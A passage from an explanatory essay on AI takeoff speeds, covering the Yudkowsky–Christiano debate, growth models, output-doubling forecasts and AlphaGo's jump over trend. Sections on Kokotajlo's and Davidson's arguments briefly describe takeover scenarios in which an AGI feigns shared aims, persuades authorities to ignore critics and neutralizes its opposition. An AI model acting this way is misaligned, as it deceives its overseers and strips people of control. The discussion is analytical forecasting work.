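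Whether people can react depends on them as well as on the AI. A commenter in a later discussion distinguished how fast AI improves in calendar time from how fast it improves relative to humans. If people can learn from AI systems and use them to study other AI systems, they may be able to keep up with changes that would overwhelm them today. The commenter doubted that this would last, because a powerful AI's thoughts would be so alien.

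These meanings are easy to confuse. According to *continuity assumptions*, continuity implies that there will be systems "somewhere in between", such as moderately general AIs and AIs that are only beginning to deceive people. Researchers could learn a lot from such systems if they lasted long enough to study, but continuous progress guarantees only that they will exist. Yudkowsky had earlier made this point about the first nuclear reactor. A pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain a chain reaction did precede it, but only by one hour.

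*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* concludes from this that many of Yudkowsky's arguments from 2008 are sound but support a fast, continuous takeoff as well as a fast, discontinuous one. Anyone deciding which to expect should therefore focus on arguments that favor one over the other.

### A smooth curve with a takeover in it

The commenter who complained about the yelling also offered a small model. Let q be the quality of AI, h the speed at which humans improve it, and r the rate at which AI improves itself, in proportion to its current quality. Then

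dq/dt = h + rq

If q starts at zero, the solution is q = (h/r)(e^(rt) − 1). At first q is small, people do nearly all the work, and the curve is almost a straight line. Later AI does nearly all the work and the curve is almost a pure exponential. AI's contribution, rq, overtakes people's contribution, h, at q = h/r.

Suppose people add 10 points a year, and AI adds 10 percent of its own quality a year.

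| Years since start | AI quality | Added by people, per year | Added by AI, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 points (100%) | 1 point (10%) |
| 4 | 50 | 10 points (20%) | 5 points (10%) |
| 7 | 100 | 10 points (10%) | 10 points (10%) |
| 11 | 200 | 10 points (5%) | 20 points (10%) |
| 24 | 1,000 | 10 points (1%) | 100 points (10%) |

AI starts doing most of the work at 100 points, about seven years in. At that point people are improving it by 10 percent a year and it is improving itself by 10 percent a year. The two rates are equal at this point for any h and r, because q = h/r is the same as h/q = r. So the curve contains a definite event, the day AI becomes the main source of AI progress, but nothing on a graph of q would make that day stand out. As the commenter noted, one could also approximate the curve by a straight line followed by an exponential, which makes the event obvious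 and gives nearly the same numbers.

The model supports Christiano's claim in the chat that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Suppose self-improvement were a thousand times stronger, so that AI added 100 times its own quality each year and could double itself in two and a half days. AI would then overtake people when its quality reached a tenth of a point, within three days of the start. In this model, a very fast self-improver overtakes people well before they could bring it to 100 points.

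The commenter called the model "nowhere near" adequate, and it is odd that progress in the model only ever slows down in percentage terms. AI improves by 110 percent a year when its quality is 10, by 20 percent when it is 100 and by 11 percent when it is 1,000. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expected such a slowdown.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Christiano replied that the comment did not undermine his position, but that this was the right kind of model to discuss, and that he had probably failed to communicate this. He had told Yudkowsky in the first chat that progress would speed up somewhat rapidly around the crossover, because the total is then the sum of two quantities and the newer one is growing faster. He asked which of his claims seemed to rule out phase changes in continuous systems.

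The models he had in mind go from exponential to hyperbolic growth. A hyperbolic curve rises so steeply that it would reach infinity on a particular date. With humans alone, he expected the efficiency of AI to double roughly every year. Once AI did most of the work, he expected a doubling to take about six months, and later ones to be shorter still. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

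12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

This is the curve 2/(2 − t), with t in years and a starting value of 1. AI is twice as good after 12 months, four times as good after 18 and eight times as good after 21. The tenth doubling takes 17 hours and the twentieth takes one minute. AI goes from a thousand times its original level to a million times in less than a day.

No real process reaches infinity, and Christiano called the later trajectory only "roughly" hyperbolic. The curve still separates the three meanings of "continuous". It has no gaps before the two years are up, and it stays on trend for anyone who has noticed that the doublings are getting shorter, but its last day would go too fast for anyone to react.

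Christiano allowed that AI progress could become extremely fast, but he denied that AI would leap from being far slower than humans at improving AI to being far faster. On his curve, a year-long doubling and a six-month doubling come before the one-minute doubling, and people would live through both. He granted that AI does make the leap in some possible models, but he wanted Yudkowsky to say which model he had in mind.

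Christiano gave two reasons to expect roughly this shape. First, an economy that can turn energy and materials into more of itself grows exponentially even if its technology never improves, and faster than exponentially if its growth also improves its technology. Sufficiently good returns to technology could produce a similar curve without physical expansion. His second reason was that economic growth has accelerated enormously over history, though he acknowledged debate about whether the data favor this particular curve or just some dramatic acceleration.

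Another commenter wondered whether the choice of curve might be an unnoticed source of the disagreement. On a hyperbolic curve, the speed of progress might equal the square of the current level, f². But if some innovations made all the others combine better, the speed might be more like f^f. The two formulas give the same speed at f = 1 and f = 2, but at f = 5 the first gives 25 and the second 3,125. The commenter had no evidence that AI follows the steeper formula, but the example shows that two people could agree about everything observed so far and still expect very different futures.

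### Reactors and steam engines

Yudkowsky, who had a threshold in mind, doubted that mediocre self-improvement would lead gradually to great self-improvement, because simple continuous models do not behave that way. He again used the example of a nuclear reactor, where he saw "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a k (new neutrons per neutron) of 0.999 and a k of 1.001.

The table starts with a million neutrons and follows them for 10,000 generations.

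| k | Neutrons after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 45 |
| 0.9999 | 368,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.0001 | 2.7 million |
| 1.001 | 22 billion |

A difference of 0.2 percent in k separates a reaction that has nearly died out from one that has grown 22,000-fold. The final number still changes smoothly with k, as the middle rows show. If AI research works this way, a slightly better AI could turn a process that stops after a few improvements into one that keeps going.

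This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that small changes in design must have small effects. It doesn't show that the effects would be sudden, because a process that has only just crossed the threshold grows slowly. At a k of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. At that k, if each round of AI self-improvement took a week, AI's ability would take 13 years to double. If each round took a minute, doubling would take less than 12 hours. The change would be abrupt only if k quickly rose well past 1 or the rounds were already very short.

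One defender of the gradual view has argued that k = 1 isn't an important threshold. On this account, AI will have been contributing to its own improvement for a long time before takeoff, slowly by human standards but at an accelerating pace. If so, people could estimate takeoff speed from how fast AI improves while humans still do most of the research.

Yudkowsky argued more broadly that physics is continuous but doesn't always produce things that "look smooth to a human brain". His example was the attacks of September 11, 2001. Nobody had to fly one small plane into a building and kill 100 people before others could fly large planes into buildings and kill 3,000. Even if somebody had, the world would have responded completely differently to the two attacks. He thought one can always find some step in a process that is continuous on some level, but that this tells people very little about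 what will happen to them.

The readers who compared AGI to a locomotive with a missing part were also arguing about whether continuous progress can contain a sudden change. People can push the incomplete locomotive at 1 kilometer an hour, and once complete it accelerates to 100. In the analogy, Christiano asks when it will be going at 20 kilometers an hour, and Yudkowsky answers that this will happen when it is already at full steam and on its way to 100. They agree that the locomotive passes through 20 but disagree about whether anyone will ever travel in one with a top speed of 20.

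The slow improvement of real steam engines fits Christiano's view. He had told Yudkowsky that what matters is whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be a really big deal. He thought they usually build it somewhat before, and that it becomes a bigger deal as they improve it.

Someone replied on Yudkowsky's behalf that the first AGI will probably look pathetic next to later ones, as the first atomic bombs do next to hydrogen bombs, though those first bombs still destroyed two cities.

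### Can the rate itself jump?

The commenter's equation shows that smooth growth can also be explosive, which both men could accept without changing their positions. But the equation can't show whether AI will suddenly become much better at improving itself, because it treats r as a constant.

Suppose instead that AI contributes nothing to its own improvement until its quality reaches 100 points, and from then on adds 100 times its own quality each year. People bring it to 100 points after ten years, when they are improving it by 10 percent a year. Thirty days later it is at about 370,000 points. The curve is still continuous, but AI has gone straight from no self-improvement to doubling its quality every two and a half days. This is the leap that Christiano denied, and it results from changing only the assumption about r.

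Christiano expected r to rise gradually because he saw improving AI without human help as a task like any other. Researchers can measure how well AI does it, and he expected the results to improve continuously, as they do on other tasks. Yudkowsky thought there was some level above which things go "whoosh", as they did with our ancestors. This is the same argument he made about a core of generality.

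The rate could also jump for more ordinary reasons. Christiano found a fast takeoff more plausible if it came from various frictions, in which case the question would largely be how efficient civilization already is. Suppose a round of AI research takes people 100 days. If AI takes over nine tenths of the work and does it almost instantly, a round takes ten days. If AI then does the rest in an hour, rounds become 240 times as fast, a far larger speedup than the tenfold one from automating the first nine tenths. Christiano's answer is that the last humans in a process add little to its output. This seems right for most commercial products, but less certain if a law or a company's safety rules require a human to approve every step.

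Another commenter worried that AI's ability to design better AI could jump while average progress stayed on trend. Designing better AI may be a fairly narrow task, and AI often improves at a particular task in sharp jumps. Progress looks steady mainly because people average it over many years or thousands of tasks. The commenter also worried that only the final step from nearly human to superhuman matters much, and that developers are far from making full use of their hardware. The commenter thought that any two of these three worries, if true, would be enough for a fast takeoff with little warning.

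### A model in which research takes time

Ord's August 2026 paper adds the time that each trip round the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. All these equations leave it out, because they assume that every gain in AI's ability immediately speeds up the next. A new method of making chips can take decades, a better way to train models takes months, and a change to the software around a model may take seconds.

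If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI can complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date. Its ability therefore never becomes infinite, however large the finite gain from each round. For the curve to reach infinity, the generation time has to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on meet this condition because they add up to four years. Rounds of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

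Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If each round of research doubles AI's ability and no round can take less than a month, the first four of Christiano's doublings still take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but each later one takes a month. After two years AI is about 45 times as good as at the start, rather than infinitely good, and after three years it is about 185,000 times as good. The minimum removes the infinity and the one-minute doublings, but most people would still call the result an explosion.

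Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. AI first improves exponentially at the speed of human research. As it does more of the work, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, AI improves exponentially again, at machine speed, until it approaches some limit and levels off. The growth rate climbs continuously from its human level to its machine level, so there is no leap of the kind Christiano denied. But the model doesn't include how long the climb takes, so someone who expects it to take five years and someone who expects it to take a week could both accept the model.

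Measuring AI progress may not settle the matter either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* stresses that feedback loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near a threshold, but measurements of AI's abilities are rough and noisy. If researchers could estimate k for AI research only to within 1 percent, they could not tell 0.999 from 1.001. Rising growth rates also do not prove a runaway toward infinity. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after, and so on, its ability would still be finite on every future date.

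Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The reports would show whether these times were getting shorter, and how fast. They would matter even if the shape of the curve never changed, because a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into every year.

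## How the output-doubling definition changes the forecast

In the comments on a December 2021 transcript from the Yudkowsky–Christiano discussions, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he thought everyone agreed that if the end came within ten years, it would probably not come through Christiano's gradual, multi-year takeoff. People therefore had to either doubt that it would come that soon or take a fast takeoff seriously, and he wondered which they did. Christiano answered that nobody should think a fast takeoff very unlikely. He had given it a 30 percent probability in his 2018 essay and was still "somewhere in that ballpark". Kokotajlo, who had missed or forgotten that figure, replied that he disagreed with Christiano much less than he had thought, since his own figure was about 70 percent.

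Kokotajlo later added a note to his comment explaining that his 70 percent was for takeoff speed in the intuitive sense. Under the output-doubling definition, his estimate was about 85 percent.

Christiano's 30 percent was for output doublings, meaning that world output doubles within one year without first doubling over four years. So the comparison that reassured Kokotajlo mixed two definitions. On Christiano's definition, the two men were 55 percentage points apart rather than 40. In another comment, Christiano gave only 10 to 20 percent for the "crazier" kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined.

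A reader then listed the forecasts as "70% soft takeoff, 30% hard takeoff" for Christiano and the reverse for Kokotajlo, and asked where Yudkowsky stood. "Soft" and "hard" were a third pair of terms for what were already two different measures.

Some of the gap probably came from different timelines, as Kokotajlo's question suggested. Suppose two people both give a fast takeoff a 90 percent chance if powerful AI arrives within ten years and a 20 percent chance if it takes longer. If one puts the chance of powerful AI within ten years at 15 percent and the other at 70 percent, their overall chances of a fast takeoff are about 30 and 70 percent, even though they agree on how likely it is under each timeline. Christiano said he didn't find the arguments for a 20 percent chance of AI within ten years very solid.

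### Bensinger's conditions

Rob Bensinger answered the reader's question about Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky would put the chance of a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling at "far less than 30%", because so many separate things have to go right:

- World output has to double within a single year at some point, and over some four-year interval before that.
- AI that can bring about the four-year doubling has to be possible before the world ends.
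- That AI must not lead to superintelligence in under four years, and superintelligence must not arrive in that time by some other route.
- Researchers have to choose to develop it.
- People have to use it to pursue large gains across many parts of the economy.
- Regulators have to let them.

He added that the first groups to get such AI might care more about basic research or safety than about the economy. The reader then guessed that Yudkowsky would give 5 percent to soft takeoff, 80 percent to hard takeoff and 15 percent to "something else", including the last because the future is hard to predict. Kokotajlo moved from 70 to 85 percent, citing Bensinger's reasons.

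Long lists of conditions tend to make any outcome look improbable. Six independent conditions with an 80 percent chance each have a 26 percent chance of all holding, but the conditions here aren't independent. If AI that could double the economy in four years were on sale, the profits would attract researchers and customers, and governments would be under pressure to allow it. Someone who shares Christiano's picture of the economy will expect most of the conditions to hold or fail together.

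The list is more useful for showing what the definition measures. The last three conditions concern what people do with AI, so a forecaster who expects AI to improve very gradually could still bet against "slow takeoff" because they expect regulators to keep AI out of most industries.

Bensinger's first condition is also necessary for a fast takeoff. If AI kills everyone while output is growing at 5 percent a year, output never doubles within a year, so the takeoff counts as neither fast nor slow under the definition. Yudkowsky had offered to avoid this problem by counting an AI that consumes the solar system as a doubling of output. Without such a convention, Bensinger's argument can lower the probability of a slow takeoff without necessarily raising the probability of a fast one by the same amount.

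### When AI's output triples every year

In the comments on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, Christiano gave a simple model of when gradual AI progress would barely show in world output until the last moment.

Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so that world output is just human output plus AI output. Fix human output at 1, call AI output a, and let a grow by a factor of g each year. Output goes from 1 + a to 1 + ga in a year, so the first one-year doubling starts when

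1 + ga = 2(1 + a), or a = 1/(g − 2)

Whether takeoff is slow depends on how much output grew in the four years before that.

| | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output when the first one-year doubling starts | Never happens | 1 | 0.5 |
| World output at that point | – | 2 | 1.5 |
| World output four years earlier | – | 1.012 | 1.002 |
| Growth over those four years | – | 1.98-fold | 1.50-fold |
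| Verdict | No one-year doubling | On the boundary | Fast |

If AI output doubles each year, total output can't quite double in a year, because human output isn't growing. If AI output quadruples each year, the one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces half as much as people do, and total output falls well short of doubling in the four years before that. If AI output triples each year (g = 3), total output misses the four-year doubling by about 1 percent, but only because the model holds human output constant. Christiano assumed some ordinary human growth as well, which is enough to make this case a slow takeoff. With human growth of 3 percent a year, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff rises to about g = 3.2.

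Faster AI growth makes the economy look more normal just before the one-year doubling. If AI output grows tenfold a year (g = 10), that doubling starts when AI produces an eighth as much as people do. A year earlier, it produced an eightieth as much.

A small difference in g can also change the verdict. With human output fixed, takeoff is slow if g = 2.9, because output grows 2.08-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling. If g = 3.1, output grows only 1.89-fold in the corresponding four years, so takeoff is fast. Two forecasters who expected these two worlds would be on opposite sides of the takeoff debate, even though the time AI takes to go from 1 percent of human output to matching it differs by only three months, at 4.3 years in the first world and 4.1 in the second.

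In the same comment, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, even though he had become more confident that Yudkowsky was wrong about a sudden leap of the kind Bensinger had discussed. He wrote that his probability of such a leap had kept falling and was below 10 percent, and that almost all of his probability of a fast takeoff was now on worlds "quite close to the proposed boundary".

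### What moves the boundary

Christiano thought AGI's economic output was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment, which would make takeoff fast if nothing else changed. But he expected several things to slow it down.

The most important factor was that AI and people are not perfect substitutes. When they do different parts of a job, they produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, so AI noticeably raises world output earlier. If world output is 1 + a + 2√a instead of 1 + a, the first one-year doubling at g = 4 still starts when a is 0.5, but output has grown 2.67-fold over the previous four years instead of 1.50-fold, so the takeoff is now slow. This formula assumes a lot of complementarity (at a = 0.01, AI raises output by 21 percent instead of 1 percent), but Christiano thought even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly.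 He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks, where people would still be needed, would by itself make takeoff clearly slow.

He also expected physical capital to slow progress. AI research needs computers and large experiments as well as researchers, so doubling the labor doesn't double the results. Some of AI's growth also came from rapidly rising investment, which gets harder to sustain once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

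Other factors have the opposite effect. Most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. If half of all AI labor went into improving AI, progress would speed up once AI labor was equivalent to millions of people, long before it reached the billions needed to match the whole human economy. Extra AI might also become more valuable as systems improve, which would raise g.

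One commenter replied that complementarity between AI and people was low enough to ignore, but called this a crux and would have thought slow takeoff likely if persuaded otherwise. This is a real disagreement about economics, which the definition helped to expose. People could disagree about complementarity while expecting the same AI systems in the same years.

Whether output doubles over four years before superintelligence also depends on when superintelligence arrives. Christiano guessed that AGI revenue was in the billions. Suppose it starts at $5 billion and triples every year. It would then take nine years to reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. If superintelligence arrives after five years, AI is earning about $1.2 trillion, or a little over 1 percent of world output, and there has been no time for a four-year doubling. Christiano found it easy to imagine AI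 adding trillions of dollars before superintelligence. He suspected that people who couldn't were mostly having trouble imagining transformative AI arriving in the 2030s, which he considered most likely, rather than the 2020s.

People can still disagree about how to measure "world output." Christiano thought some measures would probably make takeoff fast and other plausible ones would make it slow, depending mainly on how one values AI research compared with other mental work. He suggested that a charitable reading of his prediction would use the valuations of "alien accountants" who worked out the present value of everything on Earth. By that standard, he thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely.

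Ordinary accountants have a harder time measuring output, because they rely on the cost of a basket of goods. If AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper and leaves the other half alone, the same money buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If it makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the money buys only twice as many. As one commenter pointed out, an enormous difference in technology could therefore make very little difference to measured output.

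Forecasting sites have used the definition as it stands. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Christiano's wording, and its forecasters gave slow takeoff 57 percent in April 2025. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked the same site's users whether world output would double within any four-year interval before 2050. They gave it 43 percent in October 2025. The lower figure looks odd because the second question is easier to satisfy, since any four years containing a one-year doubling would normally count. The two questions had different numbers of forecasters, and some people may have answered the first as if it had no deadline, or as if the one-year doubling were certain to happen eventually. Neither figure is a forecast of how gradually AI will improve.

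### Losing control before output moves

Kokotajlo had been arguing against the measure for a year before the exchange about percentages. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) starts from what people worry about, which he calls the point of no return. This is the day (or, more probably, the extended period) when we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk. He thinks it could easily come years before output growth speeds up to about 9 percent a year or more.

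The argument is mostly about delays. Some set of AI abilities will raise growth after a delay, and some set will bring about the point of no return after a delay. Anyone who expects both events at about the same time has to show that the two sets are closely related and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know which event comes first. His argument only requires that they happen at different times, so he says uncertainty supports it.

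He then lists ways people could lose control before the economy speeds up, and one of the more convincing involves cost. AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could direct a political faction. Politics and war can also move faster than industry. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, while new products need designs, tests and factories, and must compete with established firms.

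An AI might not need to conquer anything. It might only have to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring its current opposition, which Kokotajlo describes as a small group of researchers who write blog posts. If the safety method used to build the AI has failed, plenty of respected people will already be saying that it worked, and the AI only has to agree with them. In other scenarios, no AI takes over. Rival superpowers hoard their best systems, so the technology never reaches the market, or AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problem. He also notes that dozens of actors can already cause a global catastrophe, but none can make the world economy grow noticeably faster.

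Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, but world output growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He argues that if Christiano's slow takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent of the conquests should happen before growth visibly accelerates.

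A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* thought that growth was already "pretty crazy" by 1700. The UK's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Even 0.14 percent was fast by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and 1000 AD, but the usual rough estimates are closer to 50-fold.

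Kokotajlo answered that his figures for world output showed several earlier centuries of comparable growth, so until about 1700 an observer could have attributed the acceleration to noise or recovery from disasters. The commenter gave a modern equivalent in which US output doubles in 15 years and then in 7, and a cautious observer admits that something has changed only at the end of the seven-year doubling. The commenter wasn't sure they disagreed about anything if Kokotajlo had a scenario like that in mind. Kokotajlo found that scenario plausible, though he still took seriously scenarios with a wider gap between output and control. He concluded that the Industrial Revolution supported his view less than he had thought.

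Part of the disagreement in this exchange was verbal, because the date when growth "noticeably accelerates" depends on how closely someone looks and on whether they look at the world or at its leading country.

Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. On his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that small failures give warning before catastrophic ones, the AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried about AI risk, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange.

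In the first scenario, firms need several years to deploy each new technology. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable, everyone is alarmed, and there have been plenty of warnings. Then an AGI that only pretends to share human aims neutralizes its opposition. Soon afterwards, AI research accelerates rapidly, and output growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent a year. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fast by Christiano's.

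In the second scenario, a government joins with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's major computing centers and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Replacing one person who works 2,000 hours a year would cost $20 million, so the AGI hardly affects the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opposition. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, because the AGI is expensive and has to get around restrictions and shortages of computing power. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, although by then it has been too late for years to oppose the AGI.

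### Abilities and effects

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full document behind the Open Philanthropy forecast, uses separate terms for the two sides of this argument. *Capabilities takeoff speed* is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human intelligence. *Impact takeoff speed* is how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one, which he compares to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

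Fast improvement in AI's abilities makes fast impact more likely, but either can happen faster than the other. If regulations and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy and ease only over decades, its effects take off slowly even though its abilities take off quickly. If firms adopt more advanced AI with shorter and shorter delays, the effects accelerate faster than the abilities. In Davidson's extreme version of this second case, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects, regulation prevents nearly all economic effects until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power from humanity.

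One participant in a later discussion held this kind of mixed view. They said they were mildly surprised by how smoothly AI had progressed, but they would still have bet two to one against Christiano's four-year doubling because AI was improving much faster than it was producing economic value. Someone who heard only about the bet would probably have thought this participant expected a sudden jump in AI itself.

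Davidson thinks AI's impact is probably more important than its capabilities but harder to forecast. His main measure tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, but he also reports measures based on output. One is the time it takes for annual output growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent, excluding recovery from a war or disaster. At 20 percent, output doubles in a little under four years, and he thinks people would struggle to keep up with events.

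Another is the ratio between one doubling time and the next, which he treats as the idea behind Christiano's definition. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. The ratio gives more information than a yes-or-no test, but it can classify the same path differently. In his example, successive doublings take 24 years, 8 years, 2 years and 1 year. The drop from 8 to 2 is a ratio of 4, so the path counts as fast. But it also meets both of Christiano's conditions for slow, because an eight-year doubling came before the two-year one, and output more than doubled in the four years before the one-year doubling.

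Davidson's best guess is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 followed by ratios slightly below 2. He puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20 percent, and finds it plausible that every ratio will be below 2. He calculates from estimates of past world output that all the ratios since 1913 have been below 2.

Output can also stop tracking AI's abilities. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay the same, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as bricks. The number of AGIs could grow from 100 billion to a trillion while output rose by much less than a factor of two, so an official watching growth figures would miss most of the change.

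### The case for measuring output

Davidson still finds output useful because it correlates with military power, technological progress and how much a civilization can produce. He also doubts that much besides AI could raise growth so sharply, so if growth takes off, people can reasonably attribute it to AI. Kokotajlo agrees about the attribution, since he thinks space mining and fusion power are unlikely to cause such growth in the next twenty years, but he expects the growth to come too late to be a warning.

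According to Kokotajlo's later review of his own essay, Christiano replied that he still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano gave examples of AI products with much shorter development cycles than past technologies. With shorter cycles, firms could deploy a system in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. Kokotajlo found this helpful, but it didn't significantly change his mind.

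Economic history is evidence against Christiano's view here, at least for older technologies. Matthew Barnett pointed out in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganization, and that such technologies can reduce output at first. But an AI that does office work over the internet needs far less new equipment than a factory switching from steam to electricity, so the lag before output rises could well be shorter. That argument seems weaker for building houses or power stations.

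Regulation is the other common reason to expect a lag. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short 2023 post, discusses the claim that governments will keep AI from transforming housing or medicine. It suggests a new term for a world with very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich. Rules that stop AI from building houses probably wouldn't stop people from using it for safety research, so such a world could have much of what people hope for from a slow takeoff without the growth. Another commentator doubted that the rules would hold, arguing that countries accept regulations that take away part of a 2 or 3 percent growth rate, but if some of them were growing by 20 or 30 percent, the rest would see that they were falling behind and follow.

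The output-doubling definition also has the advantage that people can check afterwards whether it was met. Kokotajlo concedes that his own five conditions lack precise criteria, but says it is better to work hard at sharpening a definition that captures what we care about than to have a sharp one that doesn't. This seems right for planning, but it doesn't help much with a bet, since two people could watch the same events and still disagree about whether the world had been strange enough.

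Stated without the words "fast" and "slow", the gap between Christiano's 30 percent and Kokotajlo's 85 percent consists of several smaller disagreements. Some of it may concern worlds just on either side of g = 3, where the two could expect nearly the same events, and some of it is about timelines. The rest is about whether firms can put powerful AI to wide use before somebody builds an AI that can take control. If the dangerous system arrives after two years and wide use takes three, growth figures will give no warning, however gradually AI has improved. If wide use takes six months, they might give a year and a half of warning.

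## AlphaGo and the Mathematical Olympiad bet: attempts to settle the dispute with evidence

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Yudkowsky often cited the match as a case of AI breaking a trend, and Christiano kept answering that it hadn't surprised him much. In the autumn of 2021 they tried to settle the dispute, first by working out how large the jump had been and then by looking for something to bet on.

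### How far ahead of trend was AlphaGo?

Christiano set out his figures in the September discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Go players measure differences in strength by the number of stones the weaker player needs as a head start to make a game fair. The best Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 they played like strong amateurs. Four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was 4 to 5 stones stronger, but one of those stones came from running it on more hardware, so it was almost exactly on trend. Christiano put it within a stone or two of the best humans, a gap that DeepMind could close with even more computing power.

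He added that this understated the jump, because AlphaGo was a prototype that was still improving quickly. DeepMind's later system gained about 8 more stones, which put Go programs 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. Christiano subtracted about 3 stones for hardware and was willing to grant that DeepMind had been about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

Yudkowsky distrusted the unit of measurement. He asked what the history of chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and he worried that somebody had searched through the past until they found a measure that made things look predictable. Going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap.

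Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. He then redid the calculation in Elo, and the jump was larger. The table uses his figures, with the earlier rate of progress at one stone or 200 Elo points a year.

| Compared with the best program of 2012 | Gain | Years of progress at the old rate | Years ahead of trend |
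|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui, in stones | 4 to 5 stones | 4 to 5 | 0 to 1 |
| DeepMind's later system, in stones | 12 to 13 stones | 12 to 13 | 7 to 8 |
| DeepMind's later system, in Elo | 3,200 points | 16 | 11 |

At least 2 of the 11 years in the last row came from hardware. DeepMind had also measured its systems partly by having them play one another, which exaggerates differences between the strongest systems. Christiano first cut the figure to between 7 and 9 years, then settled on 10 as his best guess, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

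His estimate doubled although nobody had disputed the result of any game. Yudkowsky was right that the choice of unit mattered, but the man he suspected of smoothing the curve found the larger jump. As a rough check, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* noted in 2014 that Go programs were gaining about one amateur grade a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee two years later, about eight years earlier than that estimate.

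Yudkowsky also remembered superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, giving AlphaGo only a 20 percent chance against Lee. A reader checked and found that on the day before the first game, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had AlphaGo at 65 percent, a forecast that had been fairly steady for a month, and Metaculus had it at 64 percent. This removes one of Yudkowsky's examples of good forecasters being surprised by AI. However, these forecasters already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui in October 2015, which DeepMind had announced in January. Another reader pointed to a Metaculus question on which that announcement seems to have surprised people.

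AlphaGo's ten-year lead over trend is a substantial discontinuity in Katja Grace's sense, but it didn't change Christiano's mind. He thought Go programs had been easy to improve because hardly anyone had tried. Individual programmers had set the previous records, and then a large laboratory took an interest. Yudkowsky objected that companies had been investing billions in "Better Software" at the time. Christiano answered that almost none of that money went to Go, so it was no reason to expect slow progress there.

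He then conceded that using AI to improve AI would happen "extremely fast" if it turned out to be like DeepMind's work on Go. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on the size of AlphaGo's jump and still disagree about takeoff, because they disagreed about whether AI research would be as neglected as Go had been by the time AI started doing it.

### Choosing the cases and the measure

One program can't show how often technologies jump. To find out, AI Impacts, where Grace works, asked people to suggest cases of abrupt progress and then checked nearly forty technological trends. It found ten events that clearly brought progress that would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate, on at least one measure. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the atomic bomb and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. Another 53 events produced smaller jumps,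 or jumps in trends where the data were too patchy to be sure.

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its count is probably too high for technology in general. The count also depends heavily on what one measures. The atomic bomb brought a jump in energy per kilogram of explosive equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, though it had little data.

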